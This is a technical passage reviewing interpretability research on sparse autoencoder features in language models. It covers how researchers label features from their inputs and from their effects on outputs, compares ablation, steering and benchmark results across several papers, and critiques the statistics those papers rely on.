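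Random directions reduced the variety of the text by about a third, so they aren't a neutral baseline. Other real features can be an even stricter comparison. The researchers suppressed five unrelated sets of three features that were active on ordinary text, matching each change to the size of the original. None of the 360 responses contained the codes, but 8% to 54% were degenerate by the usual checks, depending on the set, compared with 4% for the original three features. Someone who measured only general damage would have concluded that the original features mattered less than the controls.

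### An effect by an unnatural route

An interchange intervention can pass these checks and still succeed for the wrong reason. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose internal vector has three entries and whose output is the sum of the second and third. Prompt A produces the vector (2, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and prompt B produces (0, 0, 0) and an output of 0. Only the third entry causes the difference in output. The first entry also differs between the prompts but doesn't affect the output, and the second is zero for both.

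Now suppose a researcher tests a feature that points equally along the first two entries. Copying its value from A to B changes B's vector to (1, 1, 0) and B's output to 1, as if the feature mediated the difference. But the copying has used a signal from the first entry, which the output ignores, to change the second, which the model normally leaves unused. The third entry hasn't changed. Testing the entries separately would reveal the error, but in a real model the researcher first has to find the parts that correspond to them.

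## Features whose effect depends on the context

If the label "war" describes a feature's effect on outputs, it implies that the feature pushes the model toward the same words wherever it is active. Most tests of such claims average over prompts, so a feature that has one effect in half the prompts and a different effect in the rest can still score reasonably well. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues checked how often a feature's effect stays the same by removing one feature at a time in many contexts and comparing the resulting changes in the logits.

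### Comparing the effects

For each context in which a feature is active, Hoang and colleagues run the later layers twice, once on the SAE's reconstruction of the residual stream and once on the same reconstruction with the feature removed. The removal effect is the resulting change in the logit of each token in the vocabulary, so a negative number means that the feature had been raising that token's logit. Because both runs use the reconstruction, the SAE's reconstruction error can't be mistaken for an effect of the feature.

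When the researchers remove the feature, they subtract its decoder direction times its activation, so the change at that layer has the same direction in every context. Any difference between contexts, other than in size, therefore arises later in the model.

To measure agreement, the researchers scale each effect to length one, so that only its direction counts, and average the similarity of all pairs. For $n$ scaled effects $\mathbf{v}_1, \dots, \mathbf{v}_n$ with sum $\mathbf{S}$, the average directional agreement is

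$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} \mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_k = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{S} \rVert^2 - n}{n(n-1)}$$

Each product is 1 if two effects point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose that the vocabulary has two tokens and that three contexts give the effects (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The three pairs have similarities of 0.8, 0 and 0.6, which average 0.47. The second form of the equation gives the same result. The effects sum to (1.8, 1.6), which has a squared length of 5.8, and (5.8 − 3)/6 is 0.47.

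Hoang and colleagues say that a feature has a single direction if $C$ is at least 0.80. If $C$ is lower, they look for other patterns, such as effects that point in opposite directions along one line, form a few clusters, or fit within two to eight dimensions. They require at least eight contexts with a measurable effect and use at most 64.

The 0.80 threshold is stricter than it looks, because $C$ depends on every token in the vocabulary. For example, removing a feature might always lower the logit of "war" by 3 and also shift the logits of 250,000 other tokens by 0.01 each, up or down at random in each context. The squared length of each effect is 9 + 250,000 × 0.0001 = 34. Only the 9 is common to all contexts, so $C$ is about 9/34, or 0.26. This feature would fail the test even though it supports "war" in every context. Low agreement is therefore a reason to doubt that a feature has one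 overall effect, but it doesn't refute a label that names a few tokens.

### Value-like and pointer-like features

A variable in a computer program can hold a value, or it can hold a pointer, which is the address where a value is stored. Hoang and colleagues apply this distinction to features. A value-like feature carries fixed information. For example, a feature for Paris is relevant whether the prompt asks for the capital of France or compares tourist destinations, so it might be expected to have similar effects in both. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the context supplies. If the operation is copying, for example, the feature's effect should change with the word the model has to copy.

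The researchers looked for both kinds in Gemma 2 2B, using five tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Example of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | repeat the word that followed a random sequence earlier in the prompt | "enlarged", after a second "attorney impair georgia all berry" |
| Word Content | find a pair of trigger words in a list and give the label that the prompt assigns to them | "find", for a list containing "produce" and "smell" |
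| PrOntoQA | complete a rule about invented categories | "stopin", after "Every storpist is a" |
| Token Translation | translate a word in the format shown | "Apfel", for "apple" |
| RAVEL | recall which country a city is in | "France", for Paris |

The first three tasks depend on information in the prompt, RAVEL depends on facts learned in training, and translation depends on both. For every task except RAVEL, the researchers built 50,000 prompts that the model answers correctly. They called a feature pointer-like if it was active at the last token of at least 90% of a task's prompts and met a similar requirement across the task's 1,000 templates or word mappings. To find value-like features, they used an algorithm to search for a small set of features that passes RAVEL's interchange test for a city's country.

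They repeated this for three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features and trained on the residual stream after layer 12, roughly halfway through the model. A ReLU SAE is trained with a penalty on feature activity, while a TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of features per token. A Matryoshka Batch TopK SAE applies that limit across a whole batch of tokens and also trains smaller subsets of its features to reconstruct the activations on their own.

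The pointer-like sets were small, with 4 to 78 features for each combination of task and SAE, and they partly overlapped. In the TopK SAE, four of the five features for sequence copying also qualified for Word Content. None of the pointer-like features appeared in the value-like sets.

Both selection rules are loose. The "small" value-like set for the ReLU SAE contained 12,900 features, a fifth of the total, and many of them may have little to do with countries. The 90% rule could also select features that respond to the format of a task's prompts but play no part in the operation.

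### How often the effects agreed

The pointer-like column below combines all tasks and SAEs, and counts a feature once for each task it qualified for. The other columns include only value-like features with enough evidence, which leaves out 8,750 of the 19,382 that the algorithm selected.

| Pattern of effects | Pointer-like | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
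| Single direction | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| A few dimensions | 3 | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| Opposite directions or clusters | 0 | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| No definable pattern | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |
| **Total** | **239** | **7,715** | **1,167** | **1,750** |

"Diffuse" means the effects spread over many dimensions. "No definable pattern" means the feature passed none of the tests, even in looser versions, so the 159 pointer-like cases in that row are not evidence of diffuse effects. Hoang and colleagues limit their claim to the other 80, of which 74 were diffuse.

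Single directions were rare in both groups. They were slightly more common among pointer-like features (1.3%) than value-like ones (0.2%), but three cases are too few to draw conclusions from. The groups differ mainly in how often a feature's effects fit within a few dimensions. The effects did so for 14% to 36% of value-like features, depending on the SAE, but for only 1.3% of pointer-like ones. Even a fact rarely has one direction, possibly because the effect of removing a feature depends on the sentence. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a "France" feature might raise the logits of other countries in one sentence and of other languages in another.

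Part of the difference between the groups may come from the tasks. A pointer-like feature has to be active on nearly all of a task's prompts, and the answers to those prompts can be almost any word, while the correct answers in the RAVEL task are all countries. A fairer comparison would give both groups equally varied answers. Scaling every effect to length one also gives tiny effects as much weight as large ones. If removing a single feature barely changes the output, incidental changes could determine the direction of the measured effect.

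### Diffuse effects can still matter

A feature with diffuse effects might be unimportant. To test this, Hoang and colleagues removed all the pointer-like features for a task at once, at the last token of the prompt. For comparison, they removed 20 random sets of the same size, whose features were active about as often and as strongly as the pointer-like ones.

Removing the pointer-like sets lowered accuracy more than removing the random sets in all 12 combinations of task and SAE. On Word Content, removing nine TopK features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, compared with an average of 93.6% for the random sets. The smallest effect was on sequence copying with the ReLU SAE, where accuracy fell to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the random sets. The pointer-like sets contain something the model needs, but the experiment doesn't show which features in them matter.

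### Operations and token lists

Suppose that a feature's label is "copies the word that followed last time". If the label is exactly right, removing the feature should lower the logit of a different word in each prompt:

| Word the model should copy | Change for "apple" | Change for "car" | Change for "tea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| tea | 0 | 0 | −1 |

These three effects are at right angles, so $C$ is zero. With 64 different words, the effects would span 64 dimensions, and the feature would probably count as diffuse. A feature with random effects could get the same result. Averaging the changes doesn't help either. The average change for each word is −1/3 in this table, and with a thousand words it would be −0.001. The label can be a true output claim even though no list of promoted tokens would confirm it.

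Research on function vectors suggests that this happens in practice. A function vector is a direction that researchers extract from prompts with worked examples of a task, such as "hot → cold, big → small". Adding it to a prompt without examples can make the model do the task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) projected such vectors onto the vocabulary. The vector for naming a country's capital promoted "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", which suggests the label "capital cities". But when the researchers added it to a sentence about the Netherlands, the model wrote "Amsterdam". The list of promoted words shows that the vector leads to capitals, but not that the prompt determines which one.

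Todd and colleagues also built new vectors that matched the originals only on the 100 tokens the originals promoted most. Accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8% for antonyms but only from 83.2% to 58.1% for capitals, so matching the top tokens can reproduce much of a vector's effect for some operations.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found less coherent lists across 12 tasks and six newer models. Even when a function vector produced the right answer more than 90% of the time, its top 50 tokens were mostly fragments such as "aber" and "oman". On average, 0.3% to 3.5% of the top tokens were correct answers to any question in the task, depending on the model. These vectors worked best in early layers, where vocabulary projection is unreliable, but a correction fitted to each layer raised the average only from 1.8% to 2.3%.

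Hoang and colleagues suggest that steering with a fixed vector may not be enough to control operations such as copying. But the function vector experiments show that a fixed vector can control at least some operations, because the later layers combine it with the contents of the prompt. A feature may therefore still be useful for steering even if its effect on the logits is inconsistent.

### Testing a claim about an operation

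A label that names an operation can predict a different token for each prompt, so the test must use the token predicted for that prompt. Removing the copying feature should lower that token's logit, and lower it more than the logits of the words the label predicts for other prompts. The feature passes this test in every row of the table above. The joint ablation was a similar test, since it scored the correct answer for each prompt, whatever the word was, but it tested whole sets of features.

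Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, tested single SAE features this way in Gemma 1 2B. The features tend to be active just before the model completes a task. An antonym feature, for example, is active on "and" in "hot and cold". The researchers steered with each feature on prompts without examples and measured how much better the model predicted the correct answer. Most features helped with exactly one task, though translation features also helped with related translation tasks. The researchers chose the features for their ability to improve these predictions, so some improvement was expected. But they didn't exclude features that also helped with other tasks, so the features' specificity is useful discriminant evidence.

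An interchange intervention can be more revealing if the label predicts an answer that neither prompt would normally produce. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B on stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one story the correct answer is "coffee", the second drink mentioned. In another, with different drinks, it is "tea", the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the residual stream at the final token from the tea story into the coffee story. The model should output "tea" if the copied activations contain the answer itself, and "beer", the first drink in the coffee story, if they contain a pointer to the first drink.

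Copying from layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", while copying from layers after 56 produced "tea". The answer "beer" is strong evidence for a pointer because neither story leads to it without the intervention. Prakash and colleagues copied whole vectors and parts of vectors larger than an SAE feature, but the same design would work for a feature labelled "the first item".

A similar design can separate several explanations of one operation. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave models lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam" and asked what one of the people loves. They chose pairs of prompts so that copying the model's state from one prompt to the other would produce one answer if the model finds the item by its position in the list, another if it uses the person's name, and a third if it already has a direct pointer to the item. In lists of 20 groups, each linking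 three items instead of two, position determined the answer near the beginning and end but explained only about 20% of the answers in the middle. The label "finds the item by its position" would therefore look accurate on short lists but fail on much of a long one.

The same experiments show why testing one layer may not be enough. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, the information needed to find the item reached the last token at layers 16 to 18. Hoang and colleagues studied only layer 12, so for some operations they may have tested the last token before the relevant information arrived. Their tasks also differed from the ones in these experiments. They didn't test larger models or more natural text, where operations and facts might be harder to separate.

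### Features that take their meaning from the text

Some features may have no fixed subject or operation. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied frequently active features in Gemma 2 2B that come in pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions. In one text, one feature of a pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two features seemed to track healthcare and a press conference.

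Sun and colleagues steered with these features, then showed a language model judge passages that activated each feature in a pair and asked which feature each continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs that responded best to steering, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the passages came from the same text as the prompt, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the features could still have one general meaning that is hard to put into words. A label such as "the current one of two topics" might fit them, but a judge could only test it with examples from the same text, which standard steering and detection tests don't provide.

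## How often input and output evidence disagree

Steering experiments show that a label can describe a feature's inputs accurately but its effects on outputs badly. To measure how often this happens, researchers have to test the same labels against both inputs and outputs for a large random sample of features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did this for about 12,000 features from four language models.

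Their sample contained 4,160 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, 2,560 from Llama 3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, plus 2,560 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is trained to follow instructions. For each feature, they compared the usual label from activating text (MaxAct) with labels from two output-based methods, VocabProj and TokenChange, which use the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. They also tested several combinations of the three methods.

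### The two tests

In the input test, the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro read a label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated to the label. The researchers recorded the feature's highest activation in each sentence. The label passed if the average of these values was higher for the first five sentences than for the other five.

A label can pass because of a single sentence. If the activations are 0, 0, 6, 0 and 0 for the first five sentences and 0 for the other five, the averages are 1.2 and 0, and the label passes. A label that is much too broad can therefore do well. But if an SAE feature stays at zero on all ten sentences, the averages are equal and the label fails. Neurons are rarely at exactly zero, so one average is almost always higher than the other. Even a random label for a neuron would therefore probably pass about half the time, which makes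 high pass rates for neurons less impressive than they look.

In the output test, the researchers held the feature at a fixed activation while the model under study continued three short openings, such as "I think", by up to 25 tokens. They used two positive and two negative activations per opening, chosen so that the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions was 0.25 or 0.5, which produced 12 texts per feature. GPT-4o mini then read the label and three sets of 12 texts, one from steering with the feature and two from steering with random features. It had to pick the set that matched the label, which random guessing would get right a third of the time.

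The negative activations make this test harder. For a feature labelled "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions", the texts from positive activations mention epidemics and crises, while those from negative activations are about films, prices and software. The judge may therefore see no connection between the label and half the texts in the correct set.

GPT-4o mini also wrote most of the labels, and as a judge it had instructions to look for the label's literal words as well as its themes. This may favour labels written from lists of promoted tokens, because steering tends to produce those tokens. As a check on the judge, three graduate students did the same task for 100 features, and GPT-4o mini did well enough against each of them to pass a statistical test for replacing human judges. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried stronger steering on 800 features, which gave similar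 results but more degenerate text.

### Pass rates

The table shows the percentage of labels that passed each test. The margins of error are between 1.2 and 2.8 percentage points.

| Source of the label | Gemma 2, residual SAEs: input | output | Gemma 2, MLP SAEs: input | output | Llama 3.1, residual SAEs: input | output | Llama 3.1 Instruct, neurons: input | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
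| MaxAct | 56.6 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 35.1 | 30.3 | 71.8 | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| MaxAct++ | – | – | – | – | – | – | 89.8 | 39.0 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 | 56.5 | 20.9 | 37.2 | 18.2 | 64.2 | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 | 54.9 | 22.3 | 40.3 | 21.4 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| Data from MaxAct and VocabProj | 66.9 | 52.0 | 56.6 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 68.9 | 86.7 | 40.7 |
| Data from MaxAct and TokenChange | 67.0 | 61.9 | 56.4 | 46.2 | 37.2 | 68.0 | 87.2 | 41.7 |
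| Data from VocabProj and TokenChange | 53.1 | 63.0 | 24.3 | 46.6 | 20.9 | 67.4 | 72.4 | 44.3 |
| Data from all three | 66.6 | 64.9 | 55.7 | 48.7 | 36.0 | 71.2 | 86.2 | 41.8 |
| All three labels joined | 57.7 | 66.9 | 31.6 | 49.9 | 28.5 | 75.4 | 84.9 | 44.6 |

In the rows that start with "Data", the explainer saw the evidence from several methods and wrote one label. In the last row, the researchers joined the three finished labels. MaxAct++ uses labels from the research lab Transluce, which writes several candidates from activating text and keeps the one with the best simulation score.

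Labels from activating text passed the input test more often than labels from either output-based method in all four groups of features in the table, as well as for the Llama 3.1 MLP features and both types of GPT-2 feature. The lead over the better output-based method ranged from 6.5 to 33.4 points.

The output-based labels had a smaller and less consistent advantage on the output test. The better of TokenChange and VocabProj beat MaxAct by 5 to 9 points on the Gemma features and the Llama neurons. On Llama's residual-stream features, TokenChange tied with MaxAct and VocabProj was 7.6 points behind. On GPT-2's residual-stream features, MaxAct was slightly ahead of both. Gur-Arieh and colleagues overstate their results when they write that the output-based methods did better on outputs across all models and feature types.

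The output scores also look higher than they are because a third of guesses succeed. Suppose that the judge recognises the right set for a share $k$ of the features and guesses for the rest. The observed pass rate $a$ is then $k + (1-k)/3$, so

$$k = \frac{a - 1/3}{2/3}$$

For Gemma's residual-stream features, this gives 24% for MaxAct, 35% for VocabProj and 50% for the three labels joined. For Gemma's MLP features, the figure for MaxAct is 3%, within the margin of error of zero. So labels from activating text were almost useless for recognising the MLP features' effects on the output, although half of the labels passed the input test.

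Some of these failures may be due more to the features than to the labels. Labels from the best method passed the output test for only 50% of Gemma's MLP features, compared with 67% of its residual-stream features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream gradually, which would make their features harder to steer with.

Making labels fit a feature's inputs better did little to make them fit its effects on outputs. Transluce's method of selecting labels by simulation score raised the input pass rate for neurons by 4.2 points over plain MaxAct. The output pass rate rose by 2.1 points, which could be chance.

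### Why combined labels score well

A combined label had the highest score in 12 of 14 cases, which covered seven groups of features and two tests. Both exceptions were for the Llama neurons, where MaxAct++ was best on inputs and VocabProj was best on outputs. Labels from combined data usually did better on inputs, and joined labels usually did better on outputs. Having a language model summarise the separate labels into one gave worse results than the other combinations.

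Combined labels probably succeed partly because the explainer had more of the relevant evidence. But neither test penalises a label for also containing something false. A joined label gives the judge three descriptions to compare with the texts, and one match may be enough to pick the right set. A long label gives Gemini more words to put into its sentences, and one activating word may be enough to pass. The high scores therefore show that combined labels contain useful information about both the feature's inputs and its effects on outputs, but not that everything in the labels is true.

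Ratings by people broadly agree with the automated results. Six graduate students rated how well labels for 100 Gemma features described the features' inputs and their effects on outputs. MaxAct labels did better than VocabProj labels on inputs and worse on outputs, while labels based on all the data did best on both. VocabProj's lead on outputs was smaller than expected, perhaps because people find it hard to notice subtle changes across many short texts. MaxAct may have had an unfair advantage on inputs, since the students compared its labels with the same data that the explainer had used to write them.

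### Disagreement on the same feature

The table compares averages, so it can only set limits on how often a single label passes one test and fails the other. If 85.6% of the MaxAct labels for Llama neurons passed the input test and 36.9% passed the output test, at least 48.7% must have passed the first and failed the second. The share can't be higher than 63.1%, the percentage that failed the output test.

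For Gemma's residual-stream features, the pass rates on the input and output tests are similar, but the tests could still disagree on anywhere from 7.4% to 94.2% of labels. Disagreement would be lowest if all the labels that passed the output test (49.2%) also passed the input test, and highest if only 5.8% of labels passed both. If the results were unrelated, the tests would disagree on about 50% of labels.

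Labels can also pass the output test but fail the input test. On Llama's residual-stream features, 71.8% of MaxAct labels passed the output test and only 30.3% passed the input test, so at least 41.5% described the steered text well enough for the judge but failed on inputs. This is surprising because MaxAct labels are written from activating text. Most likely, many of these features stayed at zero on the short sentences Gemini invented. No method passed the input test for more than 37.2% of Llama's residual-stream features.

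A label can pass one test and fail the other even if it is right about both the feature's inputs and its effects on outputs, or wrong about both. The tests differ in difficulty, a label can pass either one by luck, and a true label can fail if the feature is hard to activate or has a weak effect. Comparing methods within a column is therefore safer than comparing the two columns for one method.

### Comparing the labels by hand

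Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read pairs of labels for 100 Gemma features, half from the residual stream and half from MLP layers. Each pair consisted of a MaxAct label and a VocabProj label. They sorted the pairs into four groups:

| Relation | Share | Label from activating text | Label from projected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | genres of storytelling, such as horror and fantasy | genres of storytelling, especially horror and suspense |
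| Complementary | 23% | political events and milestones | days, weeks, weekends and months |
| More abstract on the output side | 23% | bird species and wildlife activities | birdwatching and ornithology |
| No clear relation | 13% | notable places, organisations or events | self-reflection, purpose and generalisation |

The researchers considered only labels that had passed both tests and excluded features with a poor label on either side, so these percentages don't describe features in general. The excluded features are probably the ones whose two labels have least in common. The 13% is based on 100 features and has a margin of error of about 7 points.

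The categories also depend on how the explainer worded its labels. For the feature in the last row, TokenChange produced a label about the word "general" and its context, so the theme of self-reflection may have come more from GPT-4o mini than from the feature. Birdwatching isn't obviously more abstract than bird species. Labels from a second explainer might well have put some pairs in different categories.

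Still, even among features whose labels had passed both tests, the usual label and the projected tokens led to similar descriptions only 41% of the time. For another 46% of features, the two descriptions differed but were related, so a reader who had only one of them would have had an incomplete idea of the feature rather than a false one.

### A slight negative correlation

Paulo and colleagues compared fuzzing scores, which test labels against inputs, with their intervention score for outputs, which measures how much easier a label is to guess from steered text. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, they found what they call a slight negative correlation, meaning that features with poor fuzzing scores had somewhat better intervention scores on average.

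The correlation suggests that features whose inputs are easy to describe are, if anything, slightly less likely to have effects that are easy to describe. It doesn't show that a good input label is a bad guide to a feature's effects, because the two scores are for different labels. The fuzzing score is for a label that Llama 3.1 70B wrote from activating text, and the intervention score is for a label that the smaller Llama 3.1 8B wrote from the tokens the feature promoted.

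Paulo and colleagues had expected some features to score poorly on inputs because their role is to produce a certain kind of output, which could be appropriate in many different contexts. Words about reputation, for example, can follow text on almost any subject. It is easier for an explainer to recognize from the promoted tokens that they concern reputation than to work out from the activating text alone why the model predicts such words there.

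The correlation varies by layer. In early layers, nearly all features had low intervention scores, which left little variation to correlate with fuzzing scores. There was also little correlation in layer 41, the last layer, and Paulo and colleagues consider the reason unclear. Noise probably weakens the correlation too, because fuzzing scores can change a lot when new passages are drawn. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite the result as a negative correlation with several input-based scores, but the comparison used only fuzzing.

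### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues use scores that involve no written label. For each feature, they take the 20 tokens with the highest vocabulary projection scores, a list they call $\ell$. They then collect between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and find the most active token in each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the input score is the share of them that are also in the list:

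$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score measures whether steering makes the listed tokens more likely. The researchers give the model the opening "In my experience," and strongly raise the feature's activation, by ten times the highest activation that any feature has at that point. They then find the listed token that ranks highest in the model's predictions. If $p$ is its probability, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, the researchers calculate

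$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

The rank factor has little effect on the output score. If a token has a probability of .01, at most 100 tokens can be at least as probable, so its rank is 100 or better. With Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, the factor is at least .9996. Since the listed tokens are usually very unlikely after a neutral opening, the output score is roughly the highest probability of any listed token under steering.

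The feature for "primary" in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B has an input score of .822 and an output score of only .000005. A feature in layer 22 whose top five projected tokens are all versions of "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of .808. At a moderate strength, steering with this feature led the model to continue "She saw a" by describing a girl whose hair was a mess. At a high strength, the model only repeated "hair".

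The scores in these examples don't show that one feature has a clear input meaning and no effect, or that the other has a clear effect and no input meaning. The input score measures the overlap between two lists of tokens, so a feature with an accurate input label can score zero. If the "hair" feature were active on "her long" and "she brushed her", the label "contexts where the next word is likely to be 'hair'" would be correct, but none of the activating tokens would be in the other list. The business feature that promotes "war" would also score zero if it were most active on words such as "trade" and "bidding".

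A low output score is also ambiguous. Strong steering with the "primary" feature made the model repeat "school", but the feature's score is near zero because this effect didn't match the projected tokens. A copying feature, which promotes a different word in each context, could score just as low even if it were important to the model.

Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 features per layer, 2,600 in Gemma 2 2B and 4,200 in Gemma 2 9B. Few features scored high on both, partly because of how the scores are defined. A feature can score high on both only if it activates on certain tokens and then makes tokens from the same short list more likely. Text seldom repeats a word immediately, so a feature that detects "hair" and promotes "hair" as the next word would do little to improve a model's predictions. The rarity of high scores on both therefore can't be used to estimate how often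 labels based on inputs misdescribe a feature's effects on outputs.

### Differences between layers

In roughly the first half of the model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both.

Other evidence fits this pattern. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that VocabProj labels improved on the output test with depth, and Paulo and colleagues found higher intervention scores in later layers. But Liu and Deng found almost no coherent token lists in the first layers of Llama 3.1 8B, so the high input scores in early layers may be specific to models like Gemma 2, which use one matrix for both input and output. Projected tokens probably match actual effects better in late layers across a wider range of models.

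Among the few features with high scores on both measures, the input and output can differ and still be closely connected. One feature in layer 18 has an input score of .867 and an output score of .215. It is active on "contact", and most of its projected tokens are versions of that word. Steering with it made the model write "lenses" over and over, as if continuing the phrase "contact lenses". Features for "long" and "mission" similarly produced "term" and "statement". One difference between these features and the one for "primary" is that their typical next word happens to be among the 20 listed tokens.

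Arad and colleagues checked this with pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. For features with an input score of at least 0.1, the words in the steered text tended to be ones that often occur with the top projected token. For features with high output scores and low input scores, the value was negative on average, because the model mostly wrote the projected token itself. A label of "contact" based on a feature's inputs would thus poorly describe its output if taken literally, but someone could still use it to make a reasonable guess about the output by asking what usually comes after "contact".

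### Selecting features for steering

If the output score identifies features with predictable effects, choosing features with high scores should improve steering. Arad and colleagues first counted how many of a feature's listed tokens appeared in steered texts of up to 20 tokens. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 across all features and 1.1 to 1.4 among those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing random features made no difference. The improvement also held when they used only later layers, so it wasn't just a result of dropping early ones. But this is a weak test, because they selected features for promoting the listed tokens and then counted the same tokens.

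AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering methods, offers a more independent test. Arad and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of a concept and an SAE feature from layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, the model answered ten instructions while they steered with the feature. They used five answers to choose the steering strength and the other five for the evaluation. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The score for a concept is the harmonic mean of its three average ratings, which is low if any of them is low. For example, average ratings of 2, 2 and 0.2 give a score of 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/0.2) = 0.5.

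| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original AxBench result | .191 | .140 |
| SAE features, new run, no filter | .293 | .387 |
| SAE features, output score at least .0001 | .325 | .401 |
| SAE features, output score at least .001 | .373 | .415 |
| SAE features, output score at least .01 | .338 | .454 |
| SAE features, output score at least .1 | .546 | .470 |
| ReFT-r1, a steering method trained on examples of the concept | .630 | .401 |
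| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | .602 | .580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

With a filter that selects features by their effects on outputs, Arad and colleagues raised their AxBench score from .293 to .546 in layer 20, an increase of 86%, and from .387 to .470 in layer 31, an increase of 21%. They describe a nearly threefold improvement, but this is relative to the original AxBench result. Their own run without the filter already scored much higher than the original, which they attribute to a different sample of instructions or to instability in the judge's ratings. In layer 31, rerunning the benchmark accounts for about three quarters of the apparent improvement, and the filter accounts for the rest.

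The gain in layer 20 is large, but it appears only at the strictest threshold, and the score drops between the thresholds of .001 and .01. The filter also removes concepts along with their features, and the remaining concepts may be easier to steer towards with any method. The scores for ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting cover the full set, so a fair comparison would score those methods on the same remaining concepts. A researcher who wants to steer towards a removed concept would still need a different feature or another method.

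## Why activation data do not settle what a feature does

Two hypothetical features, Plus and Minus, activate equally strongly on the same text but have opposite decoder directions. Plus has the direction (3, 4) from the earlier toy example, which promotes "war", and Minus has (−3, −4). With the activation and rescaling from that example, Plus adds 2.2 to the logit of "war" and Minus subtracts 2.2.

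An explainer that receives only passages and activations gets the same data for both features, so any label it writes for Plus fits Minus equally well. Simulation, detection, fuzzing, intruder detection and the sensitivity test don't use the decoder, so they give both features the same score, apart from chance variation in the judge's answers. If the label is "war", anyone who reads it as a claim about the feature's effect on outputs is right about Plus and wrong about Minus, and collecting more passages would never reveal the difference.

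No single SAE would learn both features, because their contributions would cancel out and the sparsity penalty would push both to zero. Even Minus alone would be unusual if its encoder vector pointed roughly towards (3, 4), since Liu and Deng found that encoder and decoder vectors are closely aligned in SAEs for Gemma 2. Neurons are closer to the thought experiment. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares the input and output weights of neurons in 12 models. Some neurons that detect a direction in the residual stream add more of it, while others reduce it. Adding dominates in early-middle layers, and later layers tend more towards reducing. Unlike Plus and Minus, these neurons don't come in matched pairs, but a label written from activating text still wouldn't show whether a neuron adds to the direction it detects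 or reduces it.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, illustrate the problem with two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetic. It takes a magnet to tell them apart. They classify a label's score on withheld text as evidence of association. The score shows that the label predicts when the feature activates, but it doesn't show what the feature causes. In their example, the activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request. That layer may be causing the refusals, or an earlier layer may be causing both the activations and the refusals. An intervention can distinguish these cases where more observations of the same kind can't.

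### Intervention attribution

Researchers often search for the features behind a behaviour by checking which activations rise and fall with it. They then steer with those features or ablate them. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines whether such correlations can predict the effect of the intervention. The paper measures that effect with a quantity called intervention attribution:

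$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\big]$$

Here $H$ is the model's activations on a prompt, $F(H)$ is an output such as the log-probability of the correct answer, and $\Delta(H)$ is the researcher's edit to the activations. The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ lists how much the output would change per unit change in each activation, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts. If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and the edit is (0.1, 0.3), the attribution is 0.05 − 0.06 = −0.01, so the edit should slightly lower the output. Steering with Plus and steering equally strongly with Minus have attributions of the same size and opposite sign.

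Researchers can calculate the gradient with one backward pass per prompt, the same calculation used to train models. But the attribution is a linear approximation around the current activations, so it is reliable only for small edits to those activations.

### Directions that the prompts never vary

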